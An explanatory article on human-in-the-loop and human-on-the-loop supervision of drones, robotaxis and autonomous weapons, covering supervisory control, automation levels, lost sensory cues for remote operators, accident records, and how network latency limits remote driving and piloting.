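# One remote supervisor for many autonomous systems: human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision

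## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision are two ways of dividing authority between a person and a machine that can act by itself. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves or performs it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches, or stands ready for a call, and may intervene. Drone operators, robotaxi companies, armed forces and firms that run AI software agents all use the two phrases, but people use them for several different things. Many of these organizations want one person to supervise several machines remotely. Engineers write this as a supervision ratio, 1:N for one person with N machines, or m:N when a team of m people shares them. Whether one person can supervise several machines safely depends on communication links, human attention and the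 time available to react.

### Supervisory control

Both phrases build on supervisory control, an idea that the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan developed in work on remotely operated machines. In Sheridan's definition, as given in *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024), a person sets intermittent subgoals for a computer and receives information back from it, while the computer itself closes an inner control loop through actuators, the task and sensors. A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing the result with the goal, correcting, and measuring again. A car that keeps its own lane runs through this cycle many times a second, while the passenger who typed in the destination intervenes only now and then.

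Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, depict a person supervising a robot as two loops. In the lower loop, the robot senses the world and acts on it. In the upper loop, the person reads the robot's status from a screen and sends instructions back. Each extra robot adds another pair of loops. The lower loops all run at the same time, but Crandall and Cummings assume that a person attends to one robot at a time and neglects the rest meanwhile.

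"Man in the loop" once had a much tighter meaning. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, treated the pilot as a component of the inner loop, with an equation of the kind engineers write for an amplifier:

Y(jω) = K · e^(−jωτ) · (T_L jω + 1) / [(T_N jω + 1)(T_I jω + 1)]

Y relates the pilot's output to the error the pilot sees, at frequency ω (j is the imaginary unit). K is the strength of the reaction, τ is the reaction delay (normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds), and T_N is the lag of nerves and muscles. T_L and T_I represent the anticipation and smoothing that a pilot unconsciously adopts to keep a particular craft steady. In early aircraft, the system was unstable without this human component. Autopilots later took over the stabilising, and the pilot's main role became, in Smith's words, "a systems manager".

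Smith also saw drawbacks to the change. A person who takes over a running loop may need as long as 15 to 30 seconds to find the right corrections, and this delay can be catastrophic in an emergency. The person can take over properly only after actively monitoring the loop.

### What silence causes

With a human in the loop, the machine waits for the human's approval before it acts, which human-factors researchers call management by consent. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless the human objects, which they call management by exception. With the human out of the loop, the machine proceeds and nobody has the chance to object.

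In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. At level one the person does everything. At level two the computer offers a set of options, at level three it narrows them, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. At level seven it acts first and always informs the person afterwards, at level eight it informs them only on request, and at level nine only if it decides to. At level ten it ignores the person. The boundary between in the loop and on the loop lies between levels five and six, although the only difference on a screen may be the wording of one button.

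The test applies to each action, so the same machine can be supervised in both ways. A delivery drone may fly its route without approval but wait for it before lowering a parcel into an unfamiliar garden. Its operator is on the loop for the flight and in the loop for the drop. Lawmakers have required human consent for at least one action. According to LIMSWiki's *Human in the loop*, the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 stipulates that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

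Management by exception requires more of the machine, which must stay safe when it receives no input from the operator. Trujillo, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Operator Informational Needs for Multiple Autonomous Small Vehicles*, list what a small drone needs before its operator can be on the loop: an autopilot that stabilises it and the ability to follow a path, keep to a timetable, sense and avoid obstacles, and replan. These functions must be on board because the operator may not respond in time, the communication lag may be longer than the time to a collision, and the link may fail altogether.

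### The phrases in the debate on autonomous weapons

Military writers made the phrases widely known, but they changed the meaning of "loop". The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) describes an expected shift from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop", who would monitor the execution of certain decisions and keep the power to override. The loop here is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that officers use to describe combat. It has little to do with Smith's subject, the feedback loop that keeps an aircraft level.

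*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, applied the terms to weapons. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do both on their own, but an operator can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons act without any human input. Human Rights Watch warned that some systems with a human on the loop are effectively out of the loop because the supervision is so limited. This warning applies well beyond weapons, since a person can have the formal authority to override a system but no practical chance to use it.

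The Pentagon classifies weapons differently in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in November 2012 and reissued in 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator, even when an operator is supervising it. On-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons therefore both count as autonomous, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) noted of the 2012 version. In-the-loop weapons roughly match the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" class, which may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

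The match is rough because approval can be broad and can become outdated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the person's approval to attack the formation also covers hunting the tanks down one by one.

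A system's hardware also doesn't determine whether its operator is in or on the loop. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an "operator on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each engagement, which is a human in the loop. The same drone could be run either way. Hardware can rule supervision out, though. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried cameras and an onboard chip but apparently no antenna, which would leave an operator no way to send it a veto.

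### Who must act, where the person is, and how many machines

"In the loop" and "on the loop" differ only in who must act for the machine to proceed. The person's location and the number of machines they supervise are separate matters, but speakers often combine all three. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* quotes an Air Force colonel, Brandon Baker, on taking the man "out of the loop" and putting the man "on the loop". Baker explained that a pilot who now controls one aircraft would have charge of a fleet of small drones that largely operate by themselves. His explanation combines a change in who must act with a change in the number of aircraft per person. Baker also said that a human would still decide on airstrikes, so a human would stay in the loop for the most serious action.

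A person's distance from the machine does not determine whether they are in or on the loop. The Air Force's 2009 plan lists three ways pilots on the ground fly the Predator drone: manually, in monitored semi-autonomous flight, or on a pre-programmed route. A pilot who flies it manually over a satellite link is in the loop from another continent. An airline captain sits inside the aircraft but is on the loop while the flight computer follows a programmed route. A driver whose cruise control slows for the car ahead is also on the loop.

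Whether a person is in or on the loop also doesn't depend on how many systems they supervise. The same plan describes multi-aircraft control, in which one pilot handles several drones, as automating basic mission profiles "with man in the loop". The planners expected it to help cut the staffing of transit flights by up to 40%. By contrast, a safety driver who watches a single self-driving test car is on the loop.

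In practice the answers still affect one another. The machines queue for the same person if every action needs consent, and the queue limits N (researchers call the estimated limit fan-out). If no action needs consent, there is no queue, and an operator can add machines without any visible drawback. But a person who has ten machines and attends to one at a time leaves nine unwatched. Until an alert draws the person to one of those nine, its supervision comes close to the nominal supervision that Human Rights Watch described.

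### One blocked lane, four kinds of supervision

Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in a self-driving car's lane on a two-way street. To get past, the car has to cross into the oncoming lane. A person in a distant office is responsible for the car.

Under continuous monitoring, that person always has live video and the car's planned path on a screen. The car slows, assesses the gap and pulls out by itself. It continues unless the person intervenes, so it behaves the same way whether they are satisfied with the manoeuvre or have looked away.

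With help on request, nobody has to be watching when the car reaches the truck. The car stops and sends a question with camera images and perhaps a proposed route, and the person then sees the scene for the first time. The car waits for an answer, so if none comes, it stays stopped in the road and traffic builds up behind it. Robotaxi companies call this remote assistance. The person gives information or advice, and the car still drives itself. The human is on the loop for most of the trip and in the loop for this manoeuvre. The weakness is that the car will not request help if its software misreads the scene and detects no problem.

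A veto within a time window looks similar on the screen. The person sees the images, the plan and a countdown of, say, ten seconds, while the car waits behind the truck. If the person is away from the desk, the car pulls into the oncoming lane when the countdown ends, whereas under help on request it would keep waiting.

In direct remote control, also called remote driving or teleoperation, a person steers and brakes by video and the car carries out the commands, though it may also have its own emergency brake. A lack of new input is harder to interpret here, because holding the steering wheel still is also a command. If commands stop arriving, the car can only do what its designers chose beforehand, which is usually to stop. Stopping is one form of minimal risk condition, the safest state a machine can reach by itself when it cannot continue. That state may still not be very safe, for example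 if the car stops halfway across the centre line.

Real services switch between these modes within a single trip. Murphy's *Introduction to AI Robotics* (2019) sorts such schemes into manual control, shared control (the person and computer work on a task together), traded control (one hands the task to the other) and autonomy.

### Situation awareness and workload

All four arrangements assume that when the person has to act, they know what is going on and have the capacity to do so. Researchers measure this knowledge and capacity separately.

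The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1995 as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. On the blocked street, perception is seeing the truck and an oncoming van, comprehension is understanding that the van leaves no room, and projection is expecting a gap once the van has passed. A person who has not been following the machine may lack all three when taking over. Murphy's textbook calls this the human out-of-the-loop control problem. In the weapons debate, "out of the loop" instead describes who has authority.

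Experimenters measure awareness by freezing a simulation at an unannounced moment, asking participants questions, and scoring the answers against what was true in the simulation. Endsley's version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Chancey and Politowicz used it in a study of people supervising two or four air taxis. Each trial had three 75-second pauses, none in the first three minutes. Some questions tested perception, such as an aircraft's altitude or heading, and others tested comprehension, such as which sector of airspace the aircraft would enter next. This method gives better evidence than asking people how aware they felt, since they cannot report what they missed, but it requires pausing the environment, which is impossible on a real street.

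Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited capacity. The most familiar measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. As alternatives, Crandall and Cummings mention adding a secondary task, on which performance drops as the main task gets harder, and recording bodily signals. A low workload score does not prove that supervision is good. Chancey and Politowicz note that awareness can fall under low workload, through boredom and complacency, as well as under high workload, when tasks compete for attention.

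Much of the evidence on both quantities comes from "human-in-the-loop simulations", where the phrase means only that people took part. In the method Smith described in 1967, a computer simulates the vehicle, and trained test subjects operate and judge it using a model of its cockpit or surroundings. Participants in such simulations may approve every action or only hold a veto. Chancey and Politowicz's participants would count as well, although they watched recordings they could not change. A reader therefore has to check what the participants were able to do before citing such a simulation as evidence for either arrangement.

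## Supervising from the ground compared with being on board

A supervisor who moves from the vehicle to a control room can still override it but loses most of the usual ways of noticing that something is wrong. An airline captain feels a rough engine through the seat, while a drone's remote pilot has to be looking at the right number on a screen to notice the same fault. The main advantages of the move are in staffing and in keeping people out of danger. Even after decades of military drone flying, there is less evidence than one might expect on how these advantages compare with what the supervisor loses.

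### Lost cues and their substitutes

*Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the sensory information that pilots lose when they fly from the ground. It draws on official guidance for crewed aircraft and a questionnaire to drone manufacturers. When an engine fails, a pilot on board can notice a change in noise, vibration, a different feel in the controls and, with more than one engine, the nose swinging to one side. A remote pilot has none of these cues and relies on the engine instruments and perhaps a warning tone, which the pilot on board has as well.

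A pilot on board can hear ice on the wings change the sound of the engine and the airflow, feel the aircraft shake and the controls stiffen, and often see ice on the windscreen wipers. For a remote pilot, the usual sign is a change in the engine power display. Before a stall, when the wings are about to stop producing enough lift, a pilot on board can feel the controls become "mushy" and hear the airflow get quieter. A remote pilot instead has readouts of airspeed and power, and sometimes an alarm.

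The cues that a supervisor on the ground lacks are mostly ones that a pilot on board would notice while looking elsewhere. For example, a pilot studying a map can still feel vibration but would miss a change on a gauge. Losing these cues matters more when a supervisor has several aircraft and attends to one at a time.

Cameras replace only some of what a pilot on board would see and feel. A camera could show ice, but Williams points out that someone other than the pilot usually operates it, for a different purpose. Turbulence shakes the picture, but a pilot who can't feel the motion may blame a bad signal or a loose camera. After the experimental Helios drone broke up in turbulence in 2003, its makers added a display that warns of excessive stress on the airframe. Vibrating controls can also restore some cues through touch.

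Sound is easier to send to the ground. *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012) tested its value with 32 people, half of them licensed pilots, who flew a simulated drone for about 40 minutes. One group saw a readout turn red when something failed. The other group also heard engine noise and a beeping alarm. When the engine failed, 25% of the people without sound did not respond within five seconds, while everyone with sound did. Sound did not help when the heading control failed, probably because the beep was the same for every fault and could also go off during an ordinary turn, whereas the engine noise was specific to the engine.

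Smell is harder to replace. Hobbs notes in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that a remote pilot cannot smell a fire on board. Smoke and heat detectors help, but only where designers have fitted them.

Remote supervisors also lose peripheral vision and depth perception. Pilots of the Air Force's Predator drone flew it using a forward camera with a 30-degree field of view, far narrower than human vision. On a street, a view that narrow would leave out a person standing beside the car. Hans and Adamy (2025) point out in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* that flat video also makes size and distance ambiguous. They studied Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely in Las Vegas. Vay's drivers have three screens, and microphones outside the car carry traffic noise to their headphones. Lines on the video mark the car's path plus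 a metre on each side, in case somebody opens the door of a parked car. Another display shows the braking and cornering forces that a person in the car would feel.

Even with instruments, a remote pilot can lose track of basic facts. Hobbs cites one who apparently did not know that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. Another pilot, whose throttle had stuck, did not notice that the aircraft was still climbing until it was 300 feet above its assigned altitude.

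Someone on board can act physically, for example by using a fire extinguisher, wiping a dirty camera or helping a passenger out of the door. Sensors can't give a remote supervisor this ability. The supervisor can do only what the machine has motors and software for, and only while the link works. The company has to send somebody to do anything else.

### What a control room adds

Crews on the ground can change shifts while the aircraft keeps flying. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, can stay up for 32 hours, longer than any pilot should work. Hobbs adds that handing control to a station in another time zone could spare pilots night work. A new crew may also catch an earlier mistake. One pilot recounted how an incoming crew found that the route programmed for a loss of the control link would have flown the aircraft into the ground.

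Handing an aircraft from one control station to another is hazardous because the two stations can have different settings. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) describes a Predator crew that carried out the handover checklist in the wrong order, shut off the engine and the stabilising system, and lost the aircraft. In another accident, a crew sent an engine-stop command to a Shadow, a small Army drone, after it had crash-landed, but its damaged antenna did not receive the command. When the same station took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, it sent the pending command to that aircraft, which also crashed.

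Several people in a control room can also work on one emergency, including engineers who would never be on board. This helps only if it stays clear who is in charge. One pilot told Hobbs that "multiple people" feel responsible for a drone, which is why many of them run to the control station when something goes wrong. Of the five Shadow accidents that Williams linked to human factors, two involved other staff overriding the pilot's authority.

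A supervisor on the ground sometimes has better information than someone on board. If three robotaxis stop on the same street within a minute, a fleet supervisor can suspect a road closure and send the others another way, while a safety driver in one of them sees only a queue. Hobbs expects a remote pilot with a well-designed traffic display to know more about nearby aircraft than a pilot who relies on looking out of the window. Other aircraft are easy to miss by eye. In an experiment that Williams cites, observers always detected an airliner five miles away when they looked straight at it, but less than 20% of the time when they looked 10 degrees away from it.

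The clearest advantage of supervising from the ground is that the supervisor cannot die in the crash. If nobody is on board, a remote pilot can also deliberately bring a failing aircraft down in an empty place, which few pilots would do from the cockpit. NASA identified more than 280 sites for an emergency landing or crash before its Ikhana drone monitored wildfires in the western United States in 2007.

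The same distance removes the supervisor's personal stake in the outcome. Hobbs lists how losing this "shared fate" affects decisions as an open question. It could make supervisors careless, or free them from the urge to save the aircraft at a bystander's expense. Employers can record decisions and hold staff to account for them, but that pressure differs from being in the vehicle. Passengers in a robotaxi or a pilotless air taxi are still exposed to the risks that the supervisor no longer shares.

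### What the accident records show

Remotely piloted aircraft have crashed far more often per flying hour than crewed ones. In 2015 the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9 drones per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 crewed aircraft, according to figures Hobbs collected. The US Army reported 49.3 drone accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with 4.4 for crewed aircraft, and acknowledged that units under-reported the drone accidents.

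This roughly tenfold gap does not measure the effect of distance, because drones were also cheaper, with uncertified components and fewer backup systems. Williams found that equipment failure contributed at least as much as human error in most of the military systems reviewed. Richardson describes technical failure as the largest cause of remotely piloted aircraft accidents so far, and expects human factors to contribute more as the technology improves.

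In 2008 Williams re-examined the same military records to judge how many accidents a lack of sensory information had contributed to. The last column below converts the published percentages into counts.

| Drone | Accidents | Human factors involved | Missing cues contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | 239 | 68 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | 6 (19%) |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | 4 (17%) |
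| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | 2 (17%) |

These are one researcher's judgements, often based on a sentence or two of description, and three of the four rows cover very few cases. The Pioneer figure may well be too low. Many of those accidents began with an electrical or mechanical failure, and the records do not show how soon the pilot noticed it or whether earlier notice would have saved the aircraft.

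Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, analysed 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from 1997 to 2005. Crew members contributed to 48 of them, and 57% of these fitted patterns of error in perceiving the environment. This share is much higher than the Predator row suggests, but the category is also wider, since a pilot can misperceive a situation that the display shows correctly. Tvaryanas and Thompson traced most of the mishaps to organisational factors and the crews' technology.

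Much of that technology was badly designed. Predator pilots had to go through four menus to switch off the autopilot, which took about seven seconds, and the key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine. Those controls would be dangerous in a cockpit too. Better control stations could therefore close part of the gap even if they didn't restore any of the bodily sensations of being on board.

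The crash of a Predator B in Arizona in April 2006 involved both problems. The pilot accidentally shut off the engine while transferring control from one console to the other. He saw the nose dip on the video and thought the link was lost. In a cockpit, the silence and the feeling of descent would have pointed to the engine. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every warning, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite connection had dropped.

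### Comparisons on the same task

The closest to a direct comparison comes from Vay's cars. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) examined 14,292 km of driving in Las Vegas by 25 remote drivers in training, each with a safety driver in the car who could take over with the pedals or steering wheel. They counted the safety drivers' interventions only when the remote driver had failed to react or had reacted wrongly, excluding technical failures and other road users' mistakes. They found 183, about one every 78 km. Typical causes were braking too late for a sign or a red light and drifting out of the lane. All the driving was in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

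Safety drivers in the car repeatedly caught remote drivers' errors, but this does not show how much of the difference between them came from distance. The safety driver only had to watch, while the remote driver had to drive, and nobody recorded how often the same trainees would have needed correction from the driver's seat. Interventions became much rarer over each driver's first 400 km and then levelled off, which suggests that part of the problem was inexperience with the equipment. But only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 500 km, and if the weaker ones dropped out, the average would have improved without anyone learning. A further limitation is that Hans works for Vay.

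A proper test would give the same people the same vehicle, route and faults, once on board and once at a desk. None of these studies did this. Williams's 2012 experiment compared two versions of a remote station, and the accident comparisons involve different aircraft on different missions.

A fair comparison would be between one person supervising five cars remotely and five people each supervising from inside one car. No such trial seems to exist. ASSURE's FAA-funded *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviewed about 100 papers on supervising multiple drones and found no field studies with missions like those operators plan. Very few of the papers measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft, and participants generally had no piloting experience.

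### Being present and paying attention

Crewed aviation offers little evidence that having a person on board is safer than supervising remotely. Williams cites estimates that human error is involved in 70% to 80% of crewed aircraft accidents, a larger share than for any of the drone systems in the table. This does not mean remote pilots are better, because drones' equipment failed so often that human error made up a smaller share of the total. Investigators have also partly blamed many crewed accidents on complacency, in which pilots stop checking automation that usually works.

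The bodily sensations that remote pilots lack can also mislead pilots on board. In a long, gentle turn, the inner ear stops registering the rotation, and when the wings come level the pilot feels a bank in the opposite direction. According to FAA figures that Williams quotes, spatial disorientation causes 5% to 10% of general aviation accidents, and 90% of these are fatal. A remote pilot in a stationary chair does not have this problem, but it is unclear how quickly they would notice a real bank.

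The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was behind the wheel but not watching the road. A supervisor's location determines which signals can reach them, but they have to be paying attention to use those signals. A jolt or a shout may still rouse an inattentive person on board, whereas an inattentive remote supervisor depends on an alarm. Even an attentive remote supervisor can miss whatever the sensors don't capture.

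Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, has decided not to rely on the supervisor's reactions. Its ground staff will be unable to fly the aircraft by hand, even in an emergency, and a critical fault will trigger an automatic landing. Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's head of autonomy, told Aviation Week that people are "not great" at switching suddenly from a relaxed state to intense activity. Pilots in a cockpit have the same weakness. Wisk's approach requires the software to recognise every critical fault without a pilot on board to feel vibrations.

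### Safety monitors and following cars

An operator can work from several positions between on board and a distant office, and being closer is not always an advantage. The Hunter and the Pioneer used an external pilot, who stood near the landing site and flew take-offs and landings by eye with a hand-held controller, without any video delay. Yet landing errors accounted for 47% of the Hunter's human-factors accidents and 68% of the Pioneer's. One reason is that left and right are reversed when the aircraft flies towards the pilot.

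When Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat, while the company's San Francisco Bay Area service had a driver behind the wheel, InsideEVs reported. A monitor in the passenger seat has nearly everything a remote supervisor loses: motion, noise, smell, a wide view, the ability to help a passenger, and a share of the risk. But the monitor has no steering wheel or pedals, so noticing a hazard in time may not be enough to avoid it.

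In January 2026 Tesla began offering some Austin rides with no monitor in the car. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026) reported that monitors were following these robotaxis in other cars, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that nobody had officially confirmed what the following cars were for. People in a following car can see traffic closing in from behind and can reach the robotaxi on foot within seconds of a stop. But they cannot feel its brakes or smell smoke in its cabin, and the robotaxi blocks part of their view ahead. To intervene while it is moving, they would need a radio link, just as a supervisor in an office would.

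The Austin monitors had gone by June 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026), a vendor's blog post. Tesla still has remote staff, who may drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort, according to a letter from the company to a US senator, reported by Futurism. Passenger-seat monitors and following cars both need at least one person per robotaxi, so a company that wants one supervisor for many cars can use them only as a stage in testing. Removing the monitor takes away both the bodily cues and the undivided attention, so if crashes then became more frequent, no one could tell from the crash rate alone which loss was responsible.

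## The communication link: delay, loss and what the machine does without it

Once a company takes the safety monitor out of a car, a remote supervisor gets all information about the car and sends every instruction over a radio link. The link is usually the public mobile network for cars and often a satellite for long-range drones. It delays every exchange and sometimes fails, so designers must decide in advance what the machine will do when no instruction arrives.

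### One message around the loop

Suppose someone at a distant desk is driving a car remotely when a child runs into the road. The car's camera captures the scene, a computer compresses the image, and the network carries it to the control room, where another computer decompresses it and a screen displays it. The remote driver sees the child and presses the brake pedal. The network carries that command back, and the brakes engage. Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, collected example times for each stage from earlier research:

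| Stage | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the image | 17–33 ms |
| Car's computer compresses it | 17–50 ms |
| Network carries it to the control room | 25–50 ms |
| Control-room computer decompresses it | 17–32 ms |
| Screen displays it | about 44 ms |
| Person responds | 200 ms to 3 s |
| Network carries the command back | 32 ms |
| Brakes or steering act | up to about 50 ms |

Without the person, the stages add up to roughly 200 to 290 ms on a steady connection. Switching from one mobile mast to the next as the car moves adds about 40 ms on average. Jitter, the variation in delay from one message to the next, can add up to about 150 ms. Kamtam and colleagues list network delays of about 100 ms for 4G and 2,000 ms for satellite links. Delay over 5G can be as low as about 10 ms, but it reached 260 ms in some remote-driving tests.

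Published latency figures are hard to compare because some are one-way and others round-trip, and some cover only the network while others cover the full path from camera lens to screen (glass-to-glass latency).

The car keeps moving during the delay. The distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the total delay:

d = v × (t_up + t_human + t_down)

At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres per second. If the link takes 250 ms each way, the car covers 6.7 m during the two transmissions. If the person also takes 2 seconds to respond, the car covers about 33 m before it begins to slow down, and firm braking takes roughly another 13 m. At 10 mph, the car covers 2.2 m during the transmissions and about 11 m before it begins to slow down, and then needs less than 2 m to brake.

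The supervisor accounts for four-fifths of the delay in this example. Halving the network delay would shorten the distance the car travels before braking by 3.4 m at 30 mph, whereas slowing the car to 10 mph would shorten it by about 22 m. A two-second response is also optimistic for a supervisor who was not already watching that car.

### Steering with a delay

Steering is more sensitive to network delay than a single emergency stop because it consists of constant small corrections. Smith's equation for the human pilot included a reaction delay, τ, and a slow link has the same effect as a larger τ. Suppose a car sways left and right once every two seconds and the round trip takes half a second, a quarter of that cycle. The driver sees the car at its furthest left and steers right. By the time the command takes effect, the car is back in the centre and moving right, so the correction pushes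 it too far right.

Kamtam and colleagues cite a review which concluded that steady delays below 170 ms have little effect and that operators can adapt to delays below 300 ms. Between 300 and 500 ms, driving becomes difficult even at slow speeds, and above 700 ms it is nearly impossible. The experiments behind such thresholds are small, and their results differ on where performance starts to fall.

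In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot with a joystick while their commands arrived up to 500 ms late. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly at delays between 200 and 300 ms. The participants' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, which suggests they were working harder before their steering got worse.

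Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, put 20 licensed drivers through a simulated double lane change between cones, with command delays of up to 900 ms. The drivers hit more cones once the delay exceeded 300 ms, which Lim and colleagues treat as the threshold. In pairwise comparisons, however, path-following error differed significantly from the no-delay condition only from 500 ms. Chen's participants slowed down as the delay grew, but Lim's drove faster at the longest delays, as if they had given up on precision and just wanted to finish.

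The widely quoted 300 ms limit on delay depends on the task. It comes from a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues with 28 participants. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that in this study a delay of 150 ms made no significant difference, while 300 ms clearly worsened driving on a difficult course around cones but was often tolerable in simple or slow manoeuvres.

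Trautmannsheimer and colleagues combined delay with poor video in their own experiment with 25 people. Their simulator already had a delay of 413 ms between a turn of the wheel and the visible result, well over the supposed limit, and they added 100 or 300 ms. They compressed the video to either 2,000 or 500 kilobits per second. The longer delay made drivers reverse the steering wheel more often, a sign of overcorrection. With the longer delay and the better video, drivers still kept within 2 km/h of their speed under the best conditions, but the researchers could not show this for the poorer video.

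Crashes were 2.3 times as frequent with 300 ms of added delay as with 100 ms, but there were so few crashes that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.6 times, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also propose using heart signals to warn of overload. Their evidence is shaky because the results table shows heart rate and the time between beats both rising, when one should fall as the other rises.

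Heavy compression can slow a driver's reactions even without extra delay. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues in which the two strongest levels of compression significantly lengthened reaction times. At a milder level, participants felt they were doing worse, but their measured performance did not drop significantly.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) used a lane-keeping program in place of a human driver and had it steer from delayed images in 180 simulated runs. The program stayed in its lane reliably when the images were up to 150 ms old, but its completion rate collapsed between 150 and 225 ms. The limit may be different for people, who can slow down or anticipate a bend. But if their performance drops as steeply, a link only slightly slower than usual could make a car uncontrollable.

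How much variable delay harms driving is less clear. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work showing that remote drivers tolerate small, steady delays better than highly variable ones, which makes sense because a driver can learn to steer a fixed amount ahead. But Neumeier and colleagues found that variable delay did not consistently worsen driving.

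On a real vehicle, the network may not be the largest source of delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured delays of up to 750 ms between a steering command and the vehicle's response, largely because of the steering system. The researchers considered the system safe at speeds below 20 km/h.

Remote pilots often face longer delays than remote drivers. Over a satellite link, about two seconds can pass between a command and the aircraft's response. This makes landing by hand very hard, so the US Air Force had crews near the runway fly the Predator's take-offs and landings over a direct radio link, with crews elsewhere taking over in between. Aircraft performance also worsened as the delay rose from 180 to 1,026 ms when 11 drone pilots flew simulated take-offs and landings with little automation. For small drones, *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in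 Drone Control* (Singh, 2025) found that mental workload rose with latency, even though the longest delay tested was 100 ms.

A two-second delay matters much less for an aircraft flying an automatic route at altitude, although it also delays the pilot's radio replies. Air traffic controllers in simulations rated an extra 1.5 seconds on those replies as acceptable and an extra 5 seconds as mostly unacceptable.

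### What robotaxi companies told the Senate

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American self-driving vehicle companies how long messages take to travel between their vehicles and their remote assistants. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) published these one-way figures:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
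| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | – |
| Aurora | none given | none given |
| Tesla | none given | none given |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports median delays, so half of its messages take longer, and the figures don't show how much longer. May Mobility's worst-case delay is more than three times its typical delay.

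Waymo and Markey disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argues that network layout matters far more, since its two American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that Waymo's overseas assistants, in the Philippines, have two-thirds more latency than its domestic ones. Light in optical fibre takes at least 55 ms to cross the roughly 11,000 km between California and the Philippines, so distance could explain about half of this 100 ms difference.

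Markey's report, citing Neumeier's study, warns that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these companies provide only remote assistance, for which the report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he nevertheless plans a bill that would set standards for it.

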